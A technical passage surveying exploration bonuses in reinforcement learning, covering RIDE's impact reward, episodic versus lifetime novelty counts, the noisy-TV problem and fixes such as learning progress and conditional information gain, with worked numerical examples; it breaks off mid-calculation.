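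### An impact reward for an indoor robot

Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2022), in *Focus on Impact*, kept the impact term and replaced only the count. They trained a robot to explore photorealistic simulations of indoor spaces, using an impact reward as the signal for choosing where on its map to go next. A separate policy steered the robot there in moves of 25 centimetres and turns of 10 degrees. The impact term was the distance between the embeddings of consecutive camera images. Even a tiny shift in the robot's position changes the pixels, so two images almost never match exactly.

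They tried two substitutes for the count. The simpler one divides the map into square cells and counts the robot's visits to each cell, whichever way it faces. The other uses PixelCNN, a neural network that estimates how probable an image is. Let ρ be the probability it gives an image before training on that image and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is approximately

N ≈ 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

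If training on the image doubles its probability, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises by only 10%, because the network has already trained on many similar images, the pseudo-count is 10. The network keeps learning across all the training environments, so this version, unlike RIDE's table, carries experience from one episode to the next.

Bigazzi and colleagues report that their agent explored better than agents trained with other intrinsic rewards, and better than agents trained with a dense extrinsic reward computed from the buildings' layouts. They also ran it on a real robot. Impact rewards can therefore work outside grid worlds, but this task suited them unusually well. The agent had to see as much of the building as possible, and moving to places that look different comes close to doing that. In a maze with a single goal, an agent can see much of the maze without getting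 any reward from the task.

### Episodic and lifetime novelty

By 2023, the main question had shifted from RIDE's formula to the period over which a bonus should measure novelty. In an ICLR paper that year, Wang and colleagues compared combinations of lifetime and episodic bonuses on MiniGrid, with sparse extrinsic rewards and with none. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) reports that Wang and colleagues found the episodic part mattered more and the lifetime part added little.

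In a 2023 study, Henaff and colleagues found that whether a lifetime or an episodic bonus works better depends on how much the episodes have in common. With position counts, agents using the lifetime bonus nearly always solved the lava maze when there was only one layout, but they scored 0.59 when each episode used one of three layouts, 0.23 with five and 0.02 with ten. Agents using the episodic bonus stayed between 0.78 and 0.98. But when the bonuses counted game messages instead of positions, the lifetime bonus worked better, even though the maze was new in every episode.

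They explain this by the value of a feature, such as a position or a message. They define that value as the lowest expected return, under an optimal policy, among the reachable states with that feature. The message that a door has opened signals progress in every maze, so its value hardly changes between mazes. A position next to the goal in one maze may be far from it in the next, so its value can change. A lifetime bonus for a position can run out before the episode in which that position matters, while an episodic bonus resets every episode.

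They then multiplied the two bonuses, so that the agent received the lifetime bonus only on its first visit to a feature in an episode. The average returns over five runs were:

| Task | Feature counted | Lifetime | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava maze, new each episode | position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Lava maze, new each episode | message | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Corridors, one fixed map | position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
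| Key and locked room, new each episode | message | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The product never did much worse than the better of the two. On the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's or NovelD's also gave clearly better median results than E3B alone, while adding them gave no meaningful improvement. Henaff and colleagues suggest that this is because lifetime bonuses shrink during training. In a sum, the episodic bonus eventually outweighs the lifetime one, but in a product, even a very small lifetime bonus still affects which states get more reward. RIDE has no lifetime term, so it cannot benefit in this way.

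### Comparisons from 2025

Kayal and colleagues tested four simpler bonuses: a lifetime count, ICM, a bonus for random behaviour and a method that learns distinct skills. They ran each on PPO five times for 40 million steps. They did not test RIDE. With MiniGrid's usual numerical observations, the lifetime count reached the best return in the fewest steps on all four types of task, including a large room-and-key task that plain PPO struggled to solve. This does not contradict the count bonus's failures in 2020, because none of these tasks has more than four rooms.

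The advantage disappeared when the observations were images. Kayal and colleagues converted each image's embedding into a short code and counted the codes, but the resulting bonus did poorly on most tasks. ICM also struggled, even though it learns its embedding from the agent's actions. RIDE may have the same problem, since it trains its embedding in the same way. RIDE and ICM both succeeded with images in VizDoom, but the map there never changed.

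Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model*, tested combinations of bonuses more broadly. They used ICM, E3B, RE3 and Never Give Up (NGU). RE3 rewards observations whose embeddings are far from their nearest neighbours, and NGU combines lifetime and episodic novelty. They combined up to four bonuses by adding them, multiplying them, taking the largest at each step, or cycling through them, one per step. They ran the tests on eight MiniGrid tasks and eight from Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games.

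Cycling produced the best result on six of the eight MiniGrid tasks. Multiplication did relatively poorly there, especially on Key Corridor and MultiRoom, although it had succeeded on MiniHack in 2023. This is probably because one near-zero factor can make the whole product tiny, and Yuan and colleagues averaged over products of up to four bonuses. Henaff and colleagues had multiplied only two, chosen so that one was episodic and the other lifetime. Adding more bonuses did not always help either, as combinations of three tended to do best on MiniGrid and combinations of two on Procgen.

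The combinations tested did not include RIDE, but 12 of the 16 best included NGU, which has a similar formula. NGU divides its bonus by the square root of an episodic pseudo-count, much as RIDE does, but the bonus it divides is a lifetime novelty score based on RND rather than the distance between two embeddings.

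## Does RIDE pay for changes that matter to the task?

RIDE rewards a change by how far it moves the embedding, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained to capture what the agent can influence. But an agent can influence many things that are irrelevant to its task.

A change is *controllable* if it depends on what the agent does, so that with another action it would not have happened or would have turned out differently. It is *task-relevant* if it alters the agent's prospects of earning extrinsic reward. In terms of returns, the highest return the agent can now expect differs from what it would have been without the change. Neither property implies the other, and a single maze can contain all four combinations:

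| | Task-relevant | Not task-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | The agent unlocks the door to the room with the goal | The agent moves a ball from one corner to another, where it blocks nothing |
| **Not controllable** | An obstacle wanders into the only passage to the goal | Leaves blow about outside a window |

RIDE can reward both changes in the top row. The size of each bonus depends on how far the change moves the embedding and how often the agent has already seen the resulting state this episode. The formula has no term that increases the door's bonus for leading to the goal.

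The bonus also doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. In a puzzle where the agent can push boxes but not pull them, pushing a box into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. That change is highly relevant to the task, but RIDE rewards it as much as a helpful push that changes the embedding by the same amount.

### What an inverse model leaves out

The inverse and forward models train the embedding without extrinsic reward. Suppose two agents train in the same maze, one with its goal in the east wing and the other in the west. If their embedding networks started out identical and trained on the same experience, they would learn the same embedding, and both agents would get the same bonus for opening the east door. In practice the goal influences the embedding indirectly, because an agent that has found the goal goes there more often and collects more data along the route,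 but nothing in the training marks those states as useful.

The inverse model's embedding can leave out things the agent controls, because it only needs information that helps identify the agent's action, and one clue is often enough. *Did I do that?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) gives the example of an agent that moves a box by moving right. The agent's own change of position already identifies the action, so the embedding can omit the box even though the agent controls it.

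Their alternative, the Controlled Effects Network (CEN), compares what happened with what would normally have happened:

controlled effect of an action = change after that action − average change over all actions

Suppose the agent has five actions, and only "left" pushes the box, by one tile. Averaged over the five actions, the box moves 0.2 tiles. Its controlled movement is therefore 0.8 tiles if the agent pushes it and −0.2 otherwise, so most of the credit goes to the push. Under a simpler rule, a change would count as controlled whenever another action would have led to a different result. Corcoll and colleagues reject that rule because an agent standing idle beside a box would get credit for it, since the agent could have pushed the box.

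The agent takes only one action at a time, so CEN has to estimate the average. It uses a forward model with two branches. One branch predicts the change in the image without receiving the action as input, so its best prediction is the average change. The other branch receives the action and predicts the remainder.

Corcoll and colleagues tested what the two kinds of embedding contained by training simple classifiers to identify which objects had changed. They scored the classifiers by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. In the game Clusters, where the agent has to push coloured boxes to blocks of the same colour, the classifier for box movements scored 0.77 with the inverse model's embedding and 0.95 with CEN's. In another game, where pressing a button turns on a light some distance away, the classifiers for buttons and lights scored 0.99 or higher with either embedding.

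The inverse model therefore captures more than just the agent. But the classifier may have succeeded without any direct information about the lights, since an agent standing on a button is a strong hint that a light is changing. Corcoll and colleagues noticed a similar shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge, where a skull stands still only when the agent dies, so its movement is easy to guess from the agent's position. They also tested an action predictor that picks out the parts of the image it relies on. It predicted the right action about 88% of the time, but the parts it picked out were a poor guide to which boxes had moved.

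These gaps affected what agents did. Corcoll and colleagues used each embedding in the episodic part of Never Give Up's bonus, which rewards observations whose embeddings differ from earlier ones in the episode. In an empty room with no extrinsic reward, the agent with the inverse model kept to the walls and corners, where actions are hard to identify, while the agent with CEN covered the room more evenly. In Clusters, the only reward is the number of boxes in the right place at the end of the episode. The inverse-model agent learned to place one box. *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment* (Mohamed, 2021), a master's thesis on the same method, reports a maximum score of 1 for this agent and 5 for the agent with CEN. Mohamed attributes the difference to the inverse model giving all the boxes similar embeddings, whatever their colour, so that after the agent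 has moved one box, moving another no longer counts as new.

RIDE would not fail in quite this way, because it compares each embedding with the one just before it, and its MiniGrid count treats any change in the view as a new state. MiniGrid's actions also make it harder for the embedding to leave out objects. Picking up, dropping and toggling do not move the agent, so the change in the object is the only visible evidence of the action.

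The embedding can still leave out which object the agent acted on. In the Obstructed Maze, a key opens only a door of its own colour. The action is "pick up" whichever key the agent takes, so training the inverse model to predict the action does little to make the embedding encode the key's colour, even though the colour determines whether the key is useful.

Detecting more accurately what the agent controls would not solve this problem. CEN's greater emphasis on boxes helped in Clusters because the task was to move boxes. In a room full of useless boxes, CEN might lead an agent to spend more time on them than the inverse model would.

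### What RIDE paid for each action

Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the bonus that trained agents received for each type of action, averaged over 100 episodes. In MultiRoomN7S4, the averages were:

| Method | Open a door | Move forward | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

The three bonuses are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are informative. RIDE's bonus for opening a door was 2.7 times its bonus for moving forward and 6.9 times its bonus for turning. With either ICM or RND, no action's bonus was more than about 1.2 times another's. In the larger MultiRoomN12S10, the ratio of the bonus for opening a door to the bonus for moving forward was 3.6 for RIDE, 1.2 for RND and just under 1 for ICM.

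This is good evidence that RIDE's bonus favors opening doors in MultiRoom. But there are few doors, so most of the total bonus can still come from walking. A chain of seven rooms has six doors, and opening all six would earn about 0.29 at the average rate, the same as sixteen forward moves.

The numbers also come from agents at the end of training. ICM may have rewarded opening a door more than walking earlier on, before its forward model had learned what doors do. In MultiRoomN12S10, the RND and ICM agents never got past the second room, so their averages there come from a small part of the maze.

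The average for "open a door" is also hard to interpret because it combines two effects. Opening a door in MiniGrid changes the door, and it can bring part of the next room into view, since the agent cannot see through closed doors. A large value could mean that the embedding is sensitive to the door or to a sudden change in what the agent sees.

The evidence from the Obstructed Maze is weaker. RIDE's average bonus there was 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or a ball, and 0.0003 for other actions such as walking and turning. RND's was 0.0034 for opening a door and 0.0025 for other actions. The bonus for opening a door was 1.7 times the bonus for other actions with RIDE, and 1.4 times with RND. Raileanu and Rocktäschel conclude that RIDE rewards interaction with objects significantly more than moving around, and that RND rewards all actions much more uniformly, but these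 ratios are close.

Rounding makes even that difference uncertain. RIDE's figures have only one significant digit, so 0.0005 could be anywhere from 0.00045 to 0.00055, and 0.0003 anywhere from 0.00025 to 0.00035. The true ratio for RIDE is therefore between 1.3 and 2.2, and RND's ratio, which rounding affects much less, falls inside that range. The figures for keys and balls give RIDE a little more support. RIDE's reward for picking them up was about 1.3 times its reward for other actions, while RND's was 1.04 times for keys and 1.08 times for balls. With rounding, though, RIDE's ratio could be as low as 1. These figures fit the claim that RIDE favors interaction, but they do not establish it for this maze, and the contrast with RND is much smaller than in MultiRoom.

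### Mazes where the objects are useful

Even if RIDE does favor interaction with objects, it would still be unclear whether the bonus picks out useful changes, because nearly all the objects in these mazes are useful. MultiRoom is a chain of rooms, so the agent has to pass through every door to reach the goal. In the Obstructed Maze, the agent must move the ball that blocks a door, open a box to find the key, pick up the key and unlock the door. It then has to drop the key, because it can hold only one object and must pick up another to end the episode. In Key Corridor, the agent doesn't know where the key is, so opening a door to an unexplored room is a sensible way to search.

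The mazes are designed so that a bonus for interaction is also a bonus for progress. A designer could get some of the same effect without embeddings by giving the agent a small reward for each new door. RIDE has the advantage that nobody has to specify what a door is. However, its success in these mazes does not show how much it would reward the agent for opening a door that leads nowhere.

One could test this by adding objects that the agent can move but never needs to, such as balls scattered through a MultiRoom maze where they block nothing. The goal and extrinsic reward would stay the same. A second version would fix the same balls to the floor, to separate the effect of movable objects from that of a cluttered view. If RIDE's bonus favors task-relevant changes, agents should learn about equally fast in both versions. If it rewards any change the agent can control, agents should keep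 moving the balls and learn more slowly in the first version, and the gap should grow with the number of balls and the bonus coefficient.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel did not run this test. They put a useless ball in one maze, but its colour changed at random, so it tested whether the agent was attracted to noise. Their closest experiment removed the episodic count. The agent then got stuck moving between two states, a change it could control but that did not help with the task. The distance term alone therefore does not steer an agent away from useless changes.

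The count makes that loop less rewarding, but an agent could get around the count by moving objects. Suppose a four-by-four room contains three balls of different colours, and the agent stands on an edge tile from which it can see the whole room. The balls can lie on the other 15 tiles in 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 arrangements. The agent could rearrange them for all 240 steps of a MultiRoomN12S10 episode and hardly ever see the same view twice, so the count would do little to reduce its bonus. Whether a RIDE agent would do this depends on how much moving a ball changes the embedding, compared with walking into the next room.

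### The moving-obstacle test

Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest, as future work, algorithms that can distinguish desirable from undesirable impact and so avoid distractions, which they describe as actions that change the environment a great deal but don't help with the task. They also tested one case in which large changes might be harmful. In MiniGrid's Dynamic Obstacles task, the agent starts on a random tile and must reach a fixed goal while obstacles move around the grid. If it hits an obstacle, it gets a reward of −1 and the episode ends. RIDE learned to solve the task at several levels of difficulty, even though, they write, chasing the obstacles "provides large intrinsic rewards".

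The penalty makes this an easy test to pass. The largest average bonus in the MultiRoom measurements was 0.049, for opening a door. If the bonuses here were of a similar size, a collision would have to earn about 20 times as much just to cancel the penalty. The agent would also lose everything it could have earned in the rest of the episode. After a few collisions, the extrinsic reward alone is enough to teach the agent to avoid them. The extrinsic reward provides no similar reason to avoid a useless ball in a corner. If the agent spends the episode playing with the ball and never reaches the goal, its extrinsic reward is zero, the same as for an agent that has not found the goal yet.

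It is also doubtful that the obstacles gave the agent much reason to follow them. They move on their own, and if the embedding leaves out what the agent cannot influence, as intended, an obstacle's movement should hardly change it. Following one should then earn little more than walking anywhere else. Raileanu and Rocktäschel report how well the agents performed on this task but don't break down the bonus as they do for MultiRoom, so the size of the reward for following obstacles is unknown.

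The test is some evidence that RIDE does not distract agents from the task, because an agent could have followed an obstacle at a safe distance without incurring the penalty, and the RIDE agents still learned to go to the goal. But the warning is about changes that are large, controllable and useless, whereas the agent cannot control the moving obstacles and must not touch them.

### Does more control go with more progress?

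A bonus for control could still help if control and progress usually go together outside these mazes. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, collected evidence on this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters in a world that is new each episode. The researchers compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and reinforcement-learning agents. The people could play for up to 20 minutes and were given no goal or score. The researchers measured progress mainly by *achievements*, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, many of which depend on earlier ones.

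Lidayan and colleagues compared progress with entropy, information gain and empowerment. Entropy measures how evenly a player's time is spread over different states. Empowerment is the closest of the three to control. If an agent can take four actions in a state and each reliably leads to a different next state, its empowerment there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same next state, its empowerment is zero. They estimated empowerment from the transitions each player had experienced and summed it over all states.

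Adults' achievements correlated with entropy, empowerment and information gain, but children's overall achievement correlated only with entropy and empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can score high on information gain by trying many different actions that have no effect, and that children may be worse than adults at guessing which actions will work. This is mildly encouraging for RIDE, which gives no reward for an action that leaves the view unchanged.

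The result for information gain is not very stable. In the preprint *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), information gain had no significant correlation with achievements in adults either. The preprint covers 24 adults and 26 children, and it warns that all three measures are sensitive to how one defines a state.

The correlation with empowerment appeared in both versions, but the study's design makes it more likely. Crafter's achievements mark the meaningful changes that the player can control, so progress consists largely of gaining control, much as progress in MultiRoom consists of opening doors. A state also includes the player's inventory, so a player who makes more tools passes through more states. Because the empowerment measure is a sum over states, each new state can add to it.

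The comparison between groups is less favorable to empowerment. NovelD agents, which receive a bonus for moving from familiar into unfamiliar states, reached higher empowerment than the children but did no better on achievements and explored less of the map. The study included no agent trained to seek empowerment, so it cannot show whether rewarding empowerment would have produced more progress.

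Empowerment also differs from RIDE's impact. It depends on how many outcomes the agent can choose between, while RIDE's bonus depends on how large a change actually occurred. If an agent's only choice is whether to pull a lever that floods or drains an entire level, its empowerment is at most 1 bit, but every pull could earn a large impact reward.

The correlation between empowerment and task reward, as opposed to achievements, varies widely. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) reports it as 0.48, 0.61, 0.00, 0.59 and 0.41 in five sets of results. Control is moderately correlated with reward in four of them, but in the other, an agent's empowerment would not help to predict its reward.

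## Can random noise capture a curious agent?

An agent can waste time on things that nobody can predict, as well as on useless changes that it controls. If its bonus is the prediction error of a forward model, as in ICM, a source of endless randomness never stops rewarding it. The standard example is a television showing static, which gave the noisy TV problem its name.

### Why the error never falls

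Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random at every step, and the agent's bonus is the squared error of its forward model.

1. At first the model knows nothing about the screen or the rooms around it, so its errors are large everywhere.
2. The model trains on what the agent has seen. In a room where each action always has the same result, its error falls from, say, 1 to nearly 0.
3. For the screen, the best possible prediction is 0.5, the average of the two values. Whichever value appears, the prediction is off by 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. More training changes nothing.
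4. The familiar rooms now pay almost nothing, while the screen still pays 0.25 per step. The policy learns to stay in front of the screen.

An unexplored room may give a larger bonus per step than the screen, but the agent has to get there first. If that takes 40 steps through familiar rooms, the agent gives up a bonus of 10 by leaving the screen. Discounting makes the distant room even less attractive.

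### Missing knowledge and pure chance

The agent's uncertainty about a new room is *epistemic*, or reducible, because it comes from a lack of data that experience can supply. Its uncertainty about the screen is *aleatoric*, or irreducible, because no amount of data will let the agent predict the next value. A good exploration bonus would reward the agent only for reducible uncertainty, but prediction error includes both kinds.

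In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the first makes the error useful for exploration. Because of the third, even images that aren't random can distract an agent as much as static does, if they follow a rule that is too complicated for its forward model.

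RND avoids the second and third causes because its predictor has to reproduce a fixed function of the current observation. But it still gives a bonus for unfamiliar images. If a television has ten still pictures, the bonus fades once the predictor has trained on all ten. Static produces a new picture every time, so the bonus can last much longer.

Information gain separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

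information gain = H(θ before the observation) − H(θ after it)

where θ stands for the unknown parameters of the environment's dynamics and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an agent thinks a button is equally likely to open a door always or never, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the button. One press removes it, for a gain of 1 bit. The next flip of a coin that the agent knows to be fair is just as uncertain, but the result tells the agent nothing new about the coin, so the gain is 0.

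Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about the dynamics and rewards. Several other objectives that resemble information-seeking lack this guarantee and can provably reward noise more than evidence. Calculating exact information gain takes too much computation for large neural networks, so practical methods approximate it.

### The television with a remote control

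In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with only a curiosity reward, which was the prediction error of a forward model. With an embedding from an inverse model, the agents collected more game reward than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games.

Burda and colleagues tried to make curiosity fail by adding a television to a 3D maze and letting the agent change the channel. They warned that an agent that causes randomness itself can collect reward without making any progress. Agents learned much more slowly with the television than without it, though some still learned to reach the goal after training for long enough.

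*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) calls this "couch-potato" behaviour and proposes a bonus based on how many steps separate an observation from earlier ones. A new channel is only one step away from the old one, so changing channels should earn little. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) conclude from the experiment that an inverse model's embedding does not protect an agent from noise that the agent triggers.

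### RIDE and the ball that changes colour

Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran a small version of this test. They put a ball in the seven-room MultiRoomN7S4 maze and changed it to a random colour whenever the agent took one particular action. ICM's performance dropped, while RIDE still performed well. The count agent needed more training, probably because the changing colours created more states that looked new.

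They attribute this to the embedding ignoring what the agent cannot influence, such as leaves in a breeze. The ball is a harder case because the agent chooses when the colour changes, though not what the next colour is, and a change reveals which action the agent took.

Suppose the trigger is "drop", and that "drop", "pick up" and "done" otherwise leave the view unchanged. If the embedding omits the ball's colour, the inverse model cannot distinguish these three actions, so it gives each a probability of 1/3, for a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. If the embedding includes the colour, any change proves that the agent chose "drop". When the new colour is drawn uniformly from six, including the current one, the average loss on these actions falls to about 0.66. Because the network embeds each observation separately, the inverse model can detect the change only if the embeddings contain information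 about the colour, so training favours embeddings that do.

ICM's result in the same test also suggests that RIDE's embedding contained the colour. Raileanu and Rocktäschel attribute ICM's drop to its failure to predict the next colour. If ICM's embedding had ignored the colour, its forward model would have had nothing unpredictable to predict. RIDE trains its embedding the same way, so its embedding probably contained the colour too, unless the two agents' different experience led to quite different embeddings.

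The episodic count is one of two other plausible reasons for RIDE's success. An agent that stands still and keeps recolouring the ball sees only six different views. If any two colours are a distance d apart in the embedding, 100 steps of recolouring would earn about 83d without the count but only about 34d with it. Walking through 100 new states would earn more if a typical step moved the embedding more than about a third as far as a colour change.

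RIDE's bonus for doors and new rooms also does not fade, so the agent can always earn rewards from something other than the ball. Under ICM, once the forward model has learned the maze, the ball is almost the only remaining source of curiosity reward.

Later experiments confirm that noise triggered by an agent's own actions can distract it when its curiosity is based on an inverse model. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) added a control to Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The control froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. With it, an agent with ICM-style curiosity covered 12.8% of the possible positions and speeds, down from 90.9% without it. Freezing the car also leaves any agent less time to explore, but the most robust method in the test lost only about an eighth of its coverage, so lost time probably doesn't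 explain most of the drop.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested noise triggered by the "drop" action in three MiniGrid tasks. In MultiRoomN7S8, the action gave an orb a random colour, much like RIDE's ball. In Key Corridor and the Obstructed Maze, it recoloured the floor. Agents using ICM or E3B almost never reached the goal. Both methods normally use an inverse model, but this result is weak evidence about inverse models because all the bonuses used a world model's embedding, which had to contain enough detail to reconstruct the image, including its colours. Neither study tested RIDE.

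To find out why RIDE kept working despite the noise, one could train a small classifier to identify the ball's colour from RIDE's embedding, and measure the average bonus for the trigger action. One could also replace the six colours with an endless supply of new images, so that the episodic count stayed at 1. RIDE should still work if its embedding ignores the noise, but fail if it relies on the count for protection. Making the ball change colour on its own would show whether the trigger matters. Removing the count is a less clean test, because without it RIDE can get stuck moving back and forth between two states even when there is no noise.

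### Subtracting the expected noise

The most direct repair is to estimate how much of the error is unavoidable and subtract it. The forward model of Mavor-Parker and colleagues has two outputs, a prediction ŝ′ of the next observation and a variance σ̂², which is the squared error it expects to make. For each number in the observation, the bonus is

rⁱ = (s′ − ŝ′)² − ησ̂²

where η controls how much to subtract. The training system averages this over all the numbers. With η = 1 and an accurate variance, the random screen pays 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

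The model cannot simply treat everything as noise, because its loss is

(s′ − ŝ′)² / 2σ̂² + (λ/2) log σ̂²

A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second, and λ sets the balance. With λ = 1, the best variance equals the squared error, whether that error comes from chance or from a lack of training. If the variance output adapts too quickly, it can cancel the bonus for things the agent could still learn.

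Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested subtracting the expected noise from the curiosity reward on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image again, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary forward model kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs, while their model learned to reward both kinds equally. They then tested agents in four-room and six-room MiniGrid mazes with a television that an action could trigger. Both kinds of curious agent explored about equally well without the television, but only the agent that subtracted the expected noise explored much of the maze when the television was present.

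### Predicting with hindsight

In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett et al., 2023), once the agent has seen an outcome, another network summarises whatever the agent could not have predicted about it. The forward model then predicts the outcome from the state, the action and this summary. For the random screen, the summary would contain the value that came up, so the model would make no error and the agent would get no bonus.

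If the summary contained the whole outcome, every prediction would be perfect and the agent would have no reason to explore. Training therefore pushes the summary to be independent of the state and action, so that the model still has to learn whatever depends on them. Jarrett and colleagues report better exploration in difficult Atari games where the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random.

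### Paying for learning progress

Schmidhuber's answer in 1991 was to reward improvement in the predictor. Hou and colleagues found a fairly cheap way to do this with deep networks, which they call Learning Progress Monitoring. Their bonus is

rⁱ = g(o, a) − ε

Here ε is the logarithm of the forward model's current squared error. The second network, g, uses the observation o and the action a to estimate what ε would have been before the model's latest update. If the update reduced the error for opening a door from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.39. The model's error for the screen is 0.25 before and after the update, so the bonus is zero.

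A simpler method would keep the old model and compare its error with the new model's on the same outcome. Hou and colleagues avoid this because one version of the old model may predict well by chance, which would make real progress look like a loss. The average that g learns is less sensitive to chance.

On the handwritten digits, the learning-progress bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The bonus of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps to do so, and before then it was higher for the random pairs. The table gives the average coverage in Mountain Car over five runs. "Ensemble" is a bonus for disagreement among several forward models.

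| Bonus | Without noise | With triggered noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| ICM-style curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least, but it started well below the ensemble. Its six-point lead with noise is small compared with its standard deviation of 14.6 points.

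Hou and colleagues also tested agents in a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states. In one version, an agent that stood idle saw an unrelated photograph instead of the maze. In another, a wall showed random pixels, and a third had no noise. Averaged over all three, the learning-progress agent visited about 1,348 states, 95 more than the next-best method. But it averaged 1,434 with the noisy wall and, by subtraction, about 1,269 without noise. Noise is unlikely to have helped it visit 165 more states, so chance could also explain part of the 95-state lead.

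### Disagreement and conditional information gain

An ensemble bonus uses several forward models that start from different random weights. Their predictions differ on transitions that were rare in training. On the random screen, they all eventually predict 0.5, so these differences vanish even though each model still has an error of 0.25.

Joseph and colleagues extended this idea to sequences of actions. Their agent uses a learned world model to imagine 15 steps ahead, and each imagined step earns a Conditional Information Gain (CIG) reward:

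rⁱ = log(K + v − R)

K is the disagreement among five models at that step. R is the part of that disagreement that overlaps with disagreement at earlier steps in the same imagined sequence, and v is a positive estimate of the noise, based on the models' remaining errors. The agent therefore gets less reward for planning to investigate the same uncertainty twice.

Suppose v = 0.1 and two steps each have K = 1.

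1. The first step has no earlier steps to overlap with, so R = 0 and the reward is log 1.1, or about 0.10.
2. If the second step concerns something unrelated, it also earns 0.10.
3. If the models disagree in exactly the same way at both steps, R is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The second step then earns log 0.19, or about −1.66.
4. A step in front of the random screen has no disagreement once the models have trained on it, so it earns only log 0.1, or about −2.30, the lowest possible reward.

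In the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, only agents using CIG or Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards disagreement alone, still reached the goal in more than a handful of episodes. CIG agents reached it more often than Plan2Explore agents on every task. In the Obstructed Maze without noise, agents using APT, a bonus for visiting varied states, reached the goal about twice as often as CIG agents, but they almost never reached it once the "drop" action recoloured the floor.

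These agents trained without extrinsic reward, so they had no incentive to leave the noise for the goal. RIDE's agents received extrinsic reward in the coloured-ball test, which makes that test easier to pass. In a button puzzle where pressing the centre button changed the robot's colours, a combination of E3B and Plan2Explore explored the most, ahead of CIG, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why.

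### Time lost and tasks failed

An agent can spend a lot of time on noise and still succeed. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with an RND bonus against a goal-conditioned learner called SGCRL. SGCRL has no separate exploration bonus. It is given the goal state and heads for states whose embeddings resemble the goal's.

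Both agents had to cross a four-room maze from one corner to the other. In the bottom-left room, one extra number in the observation changed at random at every step, whatever the agent did. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as SGCRL, even after it had found the goal. The noise reduced the RND agent's success rate by only about 11%, from 90%, and SGCRL's by about 8%, from 98%. Success rates can therefore fail to reflect much of the distraction, at least when the agent has more time than it needs. The test did not include triggered noise, which an agent could set off from anywhere in the maze.

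Curiosity rewards can distract an agent even without noise. In a second test, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the random number with a third dimension that the agent could move through freely. The start and the goal were both on the bottom layer, so the agent never needed to leave it. The RND agent still visited about 65% of the maze's 1,331 cells, against 40% for SGCRL. None of the fixes for noise would prevent this detour, because the extra cells are new and the agent can learn to predict them. Most of these bonuses would fade once the agent had learned to do so, but RIDE's would not. Even a RIDE agent that ignored noise completely could keep collecting reward for predictable changes that it controls but that don't help with its task.

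## When does a bonus change which behaviour is best?

A distraction can slow down an agent that would still reach the goal. It can also give the agent so much bonus reward that ignoring the goal becomes the best policy under the combined reward. In that case, more training or a better learning algorithm only makes the agent find the distraction more reliably.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One door leads to the goal, which is 20 steps away. Each step on the way gives an intrinsic reward of 0.02 before scaling, and reaching the goal gives an extrinsic reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. The other door leads to a room full of loose objects. The agent can keep arranging them into states it has not seen before, so the episodic count stays at 1 and every step gives an intrinsic reward of 0.05 until the episode ends after 140 steps. The discount factor is 0.99.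 These numbers are illustrative, though the two intrinsic rewards are close to RIDE's averages for moving forward and opening a door in MultiRoomN7S4.

With bonus coefficient ω, the two returns are:

goal: 0.9 × 0.99¹⁹ + ω × 0.02 × (1 − 0.99²⁰)/0.01 ≈ 0.744 + 0.364ω

objects: ω × 0.05 × (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰)/0.01 ≈ 3.776ω

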